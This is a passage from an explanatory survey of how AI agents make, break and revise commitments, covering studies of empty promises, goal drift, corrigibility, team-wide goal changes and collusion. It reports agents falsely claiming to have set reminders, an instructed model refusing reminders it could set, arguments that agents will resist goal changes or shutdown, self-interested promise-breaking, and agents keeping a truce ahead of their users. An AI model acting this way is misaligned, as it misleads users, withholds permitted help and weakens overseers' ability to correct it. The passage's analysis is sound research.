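- The agent won't be running when the time comes and has no way to schedule the action.
- The promise depends on someone else, such as a colleague who will phone, and the agent can't pass on the request.

An observer can detect all three from the agent's reply and a list of its tools, without waiting to see what happens. Most failures to deliver, unlike empty commitments, show up only later.

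Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request to remember an allergy for next time, and gave them to four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the small models failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2 per cent and claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often, in 4.4 per cent of replies, mostly because it told users when it couldn't do what they asked.

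The 45.9 per cent figure depends on the choice of requests and on an automated checker. Just over half of the requests came from templates written for the study, and these produced more failures than real voice commands. Human reviewers also found that the checker sometimes mistook an honest refusal or a question for an empty promise. After allowing for these errors, Tang and colleagues still put the small models' failure rate at 31.5 per cent or more. GPT-6.1 Sol's figure needs a different caution, because that model also served as the judge and so graded its own replies.

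#### Having the tool and not using it

Giving the small models a scheduling tool cut their failures to 14.8 per cent. But agents sometimes promised a reminder and never used the tool to set one. This happened with 7.6 per cent of the small models' promises that needed the tool and 1.2 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. They told the model when it would run and what it could do, instructed it never to promise an action it hadn't scheduled, or had the checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite. The table shows the change in percentage points.

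| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of requests it could have met, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give an instruction | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts worked only when the model had no scheduler, since telling a model that it will stop running doesn't make it use one. The instruction prevented more bad promises, but it also made models refuse to set reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting the reply worked best overall. This makes the reply honest but doesn't set the reminder, so the user still has to find another way to remember.

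### Four causes that look alike from outside

Suppose the mason promised a 90-centimetre opening by Friday, and on Friday there is none. He may have lost interest in the window and now want only to finish the house quickly. He may still want the window but have forgotten the promise. The wall may never have been able to take an opening. Or he may have remembered the promise and been able to keep it, but taken a better-paid job instead. The carpenter sees the same solid wall in each case, and all four count towards the mason's revision rate.

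The causes need different remedies. A penalty deters a mason who is weighing a better offer but not one who has forgotten the job, and a reminder helps only the one who has forgotten. To identify the cause, a researcher has to change one thing and see whether the agent then delivers.

| Cause | Change that should restore delivery | Research that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Remove the pressure or the misleading history | Menon and colleagues, in part |
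| Forgotten promise | Supply an up-to-date record of the promise | Wei and colleagues' release study, in part |
| Promise that could never be kept | Add the missing tool | Tang and colleagues |
| Deliberate breach | Remove the gain from breaking the promise | Shi and colleagues |

Tang and colleagues can identify the cause of failures most clearly, because an agent's tools determine whether it could have kept a promise. But they can't explain every failure in their experiment, because an agent that promises a reminder and doesn't set one may have overlooked the tool or treated the promise itself as enough.

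The evidence that agents' goals change is less clear. Menon and colleagues gave a model the same goal and the same kind of pressure with and without a history of drift, so they can attribute the difference in behavior to that history. But a model that names the right goal, buys the right stocks and keeps the wrong ones doesn't seem to have changed its goal. Its failure is more like that of the clinic agents, which identified what the patient needed but didn't act on it.

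The release study gives indirect evidence of forgetting, because two models carried out far fewer cancelled promises once they had a ledger. Two other recent benchmarks, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, directly test whether an agent acts on an intention when the time comes.

Deliberate breach is possible only when an agent could keep its promise but gains by breaking it. DeepMind's Diplomacy agents were in that situation, but they were not language models. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi et al., 2026) reports that leading language models easily break public promises out of self-interest. The paper covers strategic settings, where one party can profit at another's expense, so it doesn't show how often an agent would betray a partner whose success it shares.

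CooperBench classifies 16 of the 50 failures as unkept commitments, but it can't show why they weren't kept. When a promised check is missing from the code, the agent might have forgotten it, tried an edit that failed, changed its plan or deliberately broken its word. Deliberate breach seems the least likely explanation, because neither agent stood to gain from a broken program.

A joint plan can also fail when nobody has broken a promise or changed a goal. In the group orders, the agent often acted before reading what its partner needed. In the largest category of CooperBench failures, one agent announced its plan and the other ignored it. An agent whose work doesn't fit its partner's should therefore check for messages it missed before blaming the partner.

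## Changing an AI agent's goal while others rely on it

An AI agent's partners can plan furthest ahead if its goal never changes, but its *overseers*, the people entitled to direct it, need to be able to change the goal if it turns out to be a mistake. A mason is in the same position when the carpenter wants work on a window to continue, but the client paying for the house wants to be able to order a solid wall instead.

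Suppose the mason drops the window on his own initiative with probability 0.02 a day, and the client calls it off with probability 0.03. The daily revision rate is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.049, and with the earlier payoffs the carpenter can rely on the window for up to 10 days. If the mason never dropped it on his own initiative, the carpenter could rely on it for up to 16 days. With the same client, he could plan further ahead than that only if the mason sometimes refused the client's orders.

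### Why an agent might protect its goal

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their design, will protect their *utility functions* unless their designers explicitly counteract this tendency. A utility function is the set of scores a system assigns to possible outcomes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar argument. An agent judges its options by its present goal, and one of those options is to let someone change that goal. Suppose a program's goal is to put windows in as many houses as possible. If engineers give it another goal, it will install fewer windows, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It can have this reason without fearing anything or caring about its own survival, and the argument applies equally to good and bad goals.

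Bostrom applies this only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. The same agent will readily drop a plan when it learns of a better one. An agent that protects its goal can therefore be hard to correct and still be an unreliable partner. The carpenter needs the width to stay the same, but the width is only part of the agent's plan, so the agent may change it.

Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would deliberately change its final goal, including some where others can see the agent's goals. If the carpenter could inspect the mason's goals and found only a wish to earn as much as possible, he might refuse to work with him. The mason might then earn more by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting the carpenter verify the change. Others may also reward or punish an agent for what it wants. Visible goals can thus make an agent a better partner, but an agent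 with promise-keeping as a final goal also has a new reason to resist an overseer who tells it to break a promise.

These arguments concern agents that reason consistently from a settled goal. A language model that picks up the habits of a predecessor that is drifting from its goal isn't protecting its own goal in this way, so the arguments apply more to possible future agents than to many of the models researchers have tested for drift.

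### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it goes along with changes that its creators see as corrections, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist them. The creators' view determines what counts as a correction, so an agent that accepts only the corrections it agrees with isn't corrigible.

The main argument for corrigibility is that designers make mistakes and discover some of them only after an agent has started work. If the agent cooperates, the designers can repair a mistake in its goal much as they would any other fault, but the mistake may become permanent if the agent resists correction.

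Soares and his colleagues looked for a way to make an agent with a shutdown button shut down safely when someone pressed it, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and pass the same behaviour on to any new systems it built. These conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose the agent values finishing its task at 10 and shutting down at 4. It gains 6 by keeping people away from the button. If its designers raise the value of shutting down to 12, it gains 2 by getting someone to press the button. If they set the value at exactly 10, both incentives disappear, but the agent also has no reason to keep the button working or to build it into new systems. The researchers did not find a utility function that they could show met all the conditions.

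An agent with partners may have a further reason to resist. The earlier models of teamwork favoured an agent that revises its plan only when the gain exceeds the loss to everyone. Suppose the client cancels the window because an engineer has found a weakness in the wall. The mason doesn't know this, so he sees no gain from the change, only a loss of 12 to the carpenter, and the rule tells him to refuse. The rule suits changes the mason makes himself, but it shouldn't apply to changes the client orders. The mason can still tell the client that the carpenter has already cut the frame, and let the client weigh the loss.

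### Firm against some changes, open to others

In the introduction to their study of inherited drift, Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility. They add that agents currently can't hold a goal for long, which limits how far they could deceive or manipulate people to achieve it, so making agents steadier could make them more dangerous.

An agent might resist unauthorized changes to its goal but accept authorized ones. Two of Menon and colleagues' experiments help to test this. In the first, a model managed the simulated fund for 15 steps with the goal of maximizing profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions and watched the same model for ten more steps. In the second, the system prompt stayed the same, but a user message told the model to pursue the opposite goal.

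| Model | System prompt changes to a new goal | User message contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Adopted the new goal | Kept the assigned goal in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the new goal | Usually followed the message |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard) | Kept the old goal | Usually followed the message |

The GPT-5 models resisted drift and still accepted correction, so an agent can do both. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to adopt a new goal when it should have, and it also drifted from a goal it should have kept. Making that model more or less likely to change goals in general would fix one fault and worsen the other. The version that reasons before acting did adopt the new goal, which suggests that the standard version failed to switch partly because it had trouble noticing the change.

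These models are from 2025, and Menon and colleagues gave them no way to stop the change, so the experiments show whether a model notices and follows a new goal, but not whether it would resist one. In many products the user may also set the goal, so following a user's message is a fault only where the system prompt has priority.

An agent that treats the two kinds of change differently has to know who is entitled to make each one. This can be hard. In the release experiments, models often dropped a promise because an ordinary colleague told them to. Authority over a goal also differs from authority over a promise. The client can order a solid wall, but the mason still owes the carpenter prompt news, and perhaps the price of the frame. The mason and carpenter can avoid a dispute by writing the client's power into the promise, so that the mason promises a 90-centimetre opening by Friday unless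 the client cancels the window. The carpenter then knows to include the client in his estimate of h.

### When a revision has to reach a whole team

Changing one agent's goal doesn't change what its partners are doing. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents repairing a water network when their overseers decide that delivering bottled water is now more urgent. The first agent receives the notice and replies "Understood" but keeps repairing. The second also keeps repairing, because it has lost its connection and never receives the notice. An onlooker would see both doing the same outdated work.

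Kim and colleagues therefore treat the following as separate events:

- the overseers issue the revision
- an agent receives the notice
- the agent acknowledges it
- the agent adopts the new goal
- the agent passes the notice on.

Any of these can happen without the next. In their simulation, three agents handle repairs, deliveries and some lasting duties. The researchers disrupted the work in six ways, such as changing the goal, closing a route, forging a notice, removing an agent or cutting one off. They tested each disruption with six timings, for a total of 36 cases, 24 of which involved a real change of goal.

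They first tested simple scripted agents with a deadline of 18 steps.

| What the agents do with a notice | Cases finished | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge it, adopt it if verified, and pass it on before working | 24 of 36 | Too little time, especially when an agent left |
| Only acknowledge it | 12 of 36 | Agents that had received the notice kept doing outdated work |
| Acknowledge and adopt it, but don't pass it on | 12 of 36 | Agents that hadn't received the notice kept doing outdated work |
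| Acknowledge, adopt and pass on every notice, verified or not | 18 of 36 | Agents obeyed the forged notices |

The two groups that finished 12 cases did so only where the goal hadn't changed. A team that acknowledges a revised goal without adopting it, or adopts it without passing it on, may look responsive but gets no further with the new goal.

The first group, which checked notices, finished as many cases as the trusting group under every other disruption, and it finished all six cases with forged notices. But the simulator labeled each notice for the agents as verified or not and as authorized or not, and the two labels always matched. So the result doesn't show that an agent could spot a forgery itself, or that it would question a genuine overseer who exceeded his authority.

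With 36 steps, the first group finished 34 cases. Agents using a more efficient protocol finished 35 cases by the short deadline and all 36 by the long one. In this protocol, the first agent to hear of a revision sends copies to everyone before doing anything else, the others avoid sending needless duplicates, and agents send acknowledgments only after the work is done. Most of the first group's failures therefore came from how it used its time.

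#### Making an agent tell its partners first

Kim and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model. It failed all three test runs even when nothing changed, so its failures after a revision are weak evidence about the effect of revisions. It could acknowledge, adopt or pass on a notice when told to do only one of these. When told to do all three in order, it acknowledged the notice three times.

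The researchers then gave the model a summary of its tasks and removed pointless actions from its list of choices. In a trial run, the model started its own deliveries before it had notified both partners. The researchers added a rule that it must notify both before returning to its own work, and tested the rule on four new cases.

| Help given to the model | Cases finished | Units of required work done |
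|---|---|---|
| Task summary and shorter list of choices | 1 of 4 | 33 of 39 |
| The same, plus a general reminder to coordinate | 0 of 4 | 31 of 39 |
| The same, plus advice about routes | 0 of 4 | 33 of 39 |
| The same, plus the rule to notify partners first | 4 of 4 | 39 of 39 |

In one case, the model without the rule sent its first notice one step earlier than the model with the rule, but one of its partners never received the news. Scoring the models by how soon they started to inform their team would have ranked the worse result higher.

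The rule made a difference in three cases and helped in all three. If it had no real effect, and each difference were equally likely to help or hurt, all three would still favor the rule one time in eight. The other two agents in each team were scripts, and the simulator never lost a message it had accepted. The experiment shows that the rule can work, but not how often it would help a team of capable language models.

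### When a user keeps changing the request

An agent can also mishandle a revision when it has no partners to inform and the person giving the order is clearly entitled to give it. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this with 181 tasks on websites. A user might ask for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston, then rule out overnight flights, then allow them if daytime flights cost over $150 more. Each change arrived when the agent reached a particular stage, such as finishing its first search, so slow and fast agents received it at comparable points in the task.

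The five models met 60 to 74 per cent of the requirements on average, but completed only 28 to 43 per cent of the tasks in full. Their first response to a revision was sensible about two-thirds of the time, but this didn't guarantee that they would satisfy the revision in the end. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, the average satisfaction score was 0.72 for revisions that got a sensible first response and 0.70 for the rest. In one failed run, an agent worked out that a change had made a cheaper option acceptable, but then chose a more expensive one.

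Changing a request midway isn't always harmful. Zhang and colleagues took 30 tasks in which users only added requirements and compared them with versions that stated everything at the start. Adding requirements gradually gave better results in 32 per cent of the comparisons, worse in 28 per cent and the same in the rest.

The researchers also varied what one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, kept when a revision arrived.

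| Response to a revision | Average share of requirements met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the original messages | 65% | 50 |
| Carry on with one rewritten statement of the whole request | 72% | 45 |
| Clear the history but keep the browser as it is | 65% | 54 |
| Clear the history, keep the browser and rewrite the request | 66% | 53 |
| Clear the history and restart the browser | 59% | 60 |
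| Clear the history, restart the browser and rewrite the request | 53% | 62 |

The agent did best when it rewrote its goal and kept its existing work. Restarting the browser discarded progress that was still useful. This evidence comes from one model on a subset of the tasks, and that model also judged the results of all five models, including its own.

#### Old requests that keep influencing the answer

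*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether requests a user has withdrawn still affect what an agent does. Its test, IntentFlux, turns tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. IntentFlux keeps a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

Eight models got full marks on 58 to 64 per cent of the tasks when they received the final request in a single message, but on 18 to 26 per cent in the hardest conversations, which ended with the same request. The length of the conversations explains little of this drop. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a long conversation without revisions, and 0.47 for an equally long conversation with revisions.

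Some failures had causes other than obeying an old request. Agents often dropped a deleted requirement correctly, but in tasks that involved calling software tools, they commonly put a new value in the wrong place, as if the client had changed the window's width to 110 and the mason had made it 110 high. An agent has to understand both which instruction is the latest and which part of the plan it replaces.

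A user can help by finishing with a complete statement of what she now wants. When agents used tools in a live simulation, the partial-credit score fell by 0.10 without this statement, and including it removed the measured loss. These failure rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary conversations, because the conversations in IntentFlux contain unusually many reversals and another language model played the user.

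### How well the proposed remedies work

#### A record of open commitments

Zhang and colleagues gave a model a record of the requirements still in force, and a second program updated that record after every message. The average score rose from 0.37 to 0.47. With ordinary summaries of the conversation, the scores were 0.35 and 0.39, perhaps because a summary can include both an old requirement and its replacement without making clear which one applies.

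Even a perfect record raised the score only to 0.55, compared with 0.78 for a single message. The old conversation was still there, and the model kept making mistakes even when it had the right list. The researchers also couldn't show that their record was better than having a model recap the request with the same amount of computing. The benefit may therefore come from restating the current goal, whatever the form.

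For promises to several people, the record also needs to include who may cancel each one, as the release study showed.

#### Promises that software can check

In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cooperate in the video game Minecraft. In one task, the first agent knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, and the second knows which of them is supposed to make it. The agents send each other proposals, each listing the steps the sender will take and the steps it wants its partner to take. If the two sets of steps fit together, software records a commitment in Singh's form. For example, the first agent might owe the second some planks, and the second might owe a finished table once the planks arrive. The software then checks the agents' inventories to see whether each has delivered.

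Agents using the same DeepSeek model completed all 768 trials with these structured promises and 766 of 768 with ordinary dialogue. Dialogue succeeded so often that the promises could barely improve on its success rate, but it required 2.8 times as much generated text.

The checks were more useful for finding out what had gone wrong. In runs where a model first had to interpret a written description of the task, 2,198 trials failed after the agents had made a commitment. In 2,181, the agents did what they had promised, but they had promised the wrong thing. The other 17 failed while the agents were carrying out the promise. CooperBench could identify when promised code was missing but often not why. Checks like these would at least distinguish broken promises from mistaken ones.

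Zhu and colleagues tested pairs of agents in worlds that didn't change, with reliable messages and a fixed set of skills. Checking for a crafting table is also much easier than checking whether an agent has kept a promise to write a clear report.

#### Notice before going on

In the opening example, the carpenter could rely on the window for 10 days when both the mason and the client might change their minds. If he hears of any change early enough to save work worth 3, as in the earlier calculation, the limit rises to 16 days. It would rise by the same amount if the mason never changed his mind. Early notice also leaves the client with the same power to change their mind.

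Kim and colleagues' four cases are direct but limited evidence that a firm rule works better than a reminder. Their rule also needs an exception. If the old goal has become dangerous, agents should stop working on it before informing anyone, and an overseer should be able to stop a harmful agent without giving partners a week's notice.

#### Handing over unfinished duties

When an agent leaves, its partners need to know what it has left undone. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, an absent agent's tasks stay assigned to it until another agent claims them, and a claim succeeds only if the owner has actually left. This prevents two agents from taking the same task, or one agent from taking work from a partner that has only lost its connection.

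Under the efficient protocol, teams that lost a member finished five of six cases by the short deadline and all six by the long one. Teams using the slower protocol finished none by the short deadline and four by the long one, because the only agent that knew about the new goal could leave before telling anyone. A successor therefore needs the latest goal as well as the list of tasks. The researchers never tested the teams without the handover rule, so the results don't show how much it contributed. The register of owners also kept working even when communication failed.

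It is less clear how much of the departing agent's history to pass on. Menon and colleagues found that a successor could inherit drift from a full record. But in DynaRev, the model did better with a rewritten goal and its full history than with the rewritten goal alone. That history was the model's own, and the model hadn't spent 30 steps pursuing the wrong goal. A cautious designer could put the current goal and open duties first and keep the full history available for checking.

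### What cooperative AI asks of commitment

In 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research agenda for *cooperative AI*, the study of how AI systems can help people and machines work together. They listed commitment among the abilities that cooperation needs, along with understanding, communication and institutions. They treated commitment mainly as a problem of credibility, since a partner may have reason to doubt a promise that the agent would gain by breaking.

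Records, notices and handovers help an agent that is already trying to keep its word, but they don't reduce what an agent gains by breaking a promise. Checkable promises come closer to the agenda's aim because they let others enforce a penalty or update the agent's reputation, though the penalty has to come from another source.

The ability to make credible commitments can help AI agents cooperate, but it can also help them do harm. Lewis Hammond and colleagues discussed both effects in a 2025 report on the risks of many AI agents acting together.

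#### Keeping to a bad plan

An agent can fulfill a commitment that no longer serves anyone. In one GenCoord test, researchers deliberately gave agents the wrong information about which of them should make the product. Over 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, but never completed the task as originally assigned.

Longer commitments improved results in GenCoord. Agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded in 98.1 per cent of trials on unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 91.3 per cent for agents that decided one step at a time. But nothing in the GenCoord worlds changed while the agents worked, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much agents would lose by revising a long commitment. The bold robots in Tileworld also did well when their world changed slowly.

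Limits on revision can cause similar trouble. A rule that keeps a vehicle close to its announced path would also block a large correction unless an overseer can lift the rule.

#### Threats

Suppose the mason threatens to knock down the wall unless the carpenter pays him 8. Knocking it down would cost the mason 3 and the carpenter 12. The carpenter can ignore the threat, because the mason would lose money by carrying it out. If the mason instead sets up a machine that will automatically demolish the wall unless the money arrives, the carpenter does better to pay. But if the carpenter has already bound himself never to pay, the wall comes down and the two lose 15 between them, even though either commitment might have worked alone.

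#### Collusion

Commitment can also help partners at the expense of people outside the partnership. Suppose two masons bid for a job that would cost either of them 60. If both bid 100, each has an even chance of earning 40, or 20 on average. A mason who bids 90 instead wins the job and earns 30, so each has a reason to undercut the other, and the client gets a lower price. If the masons can make a binding promise to bid 100, the client pays 100. Software that lets each mason verify the other's bid would make the promise easier to keep.

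In Anthropic's experiment with rival programs, some AI agents put keeping a truce with each other ahead of their users.

#### An overseer who can cancel

An overseer's power to cancel an agent's commitments reduces all these dangers. The client can release the mason from a bad plan, switch off the demolition machine or forbid the agreement on bids. But if the carpenter knows the client can cancel anything, he may also doubt the mason's honest promises. The power weakens threats more than promises only if the overseer has a record of stopping threats and honouring promises. The carpenter must therefore judge the client's reliability as well as the mason's.
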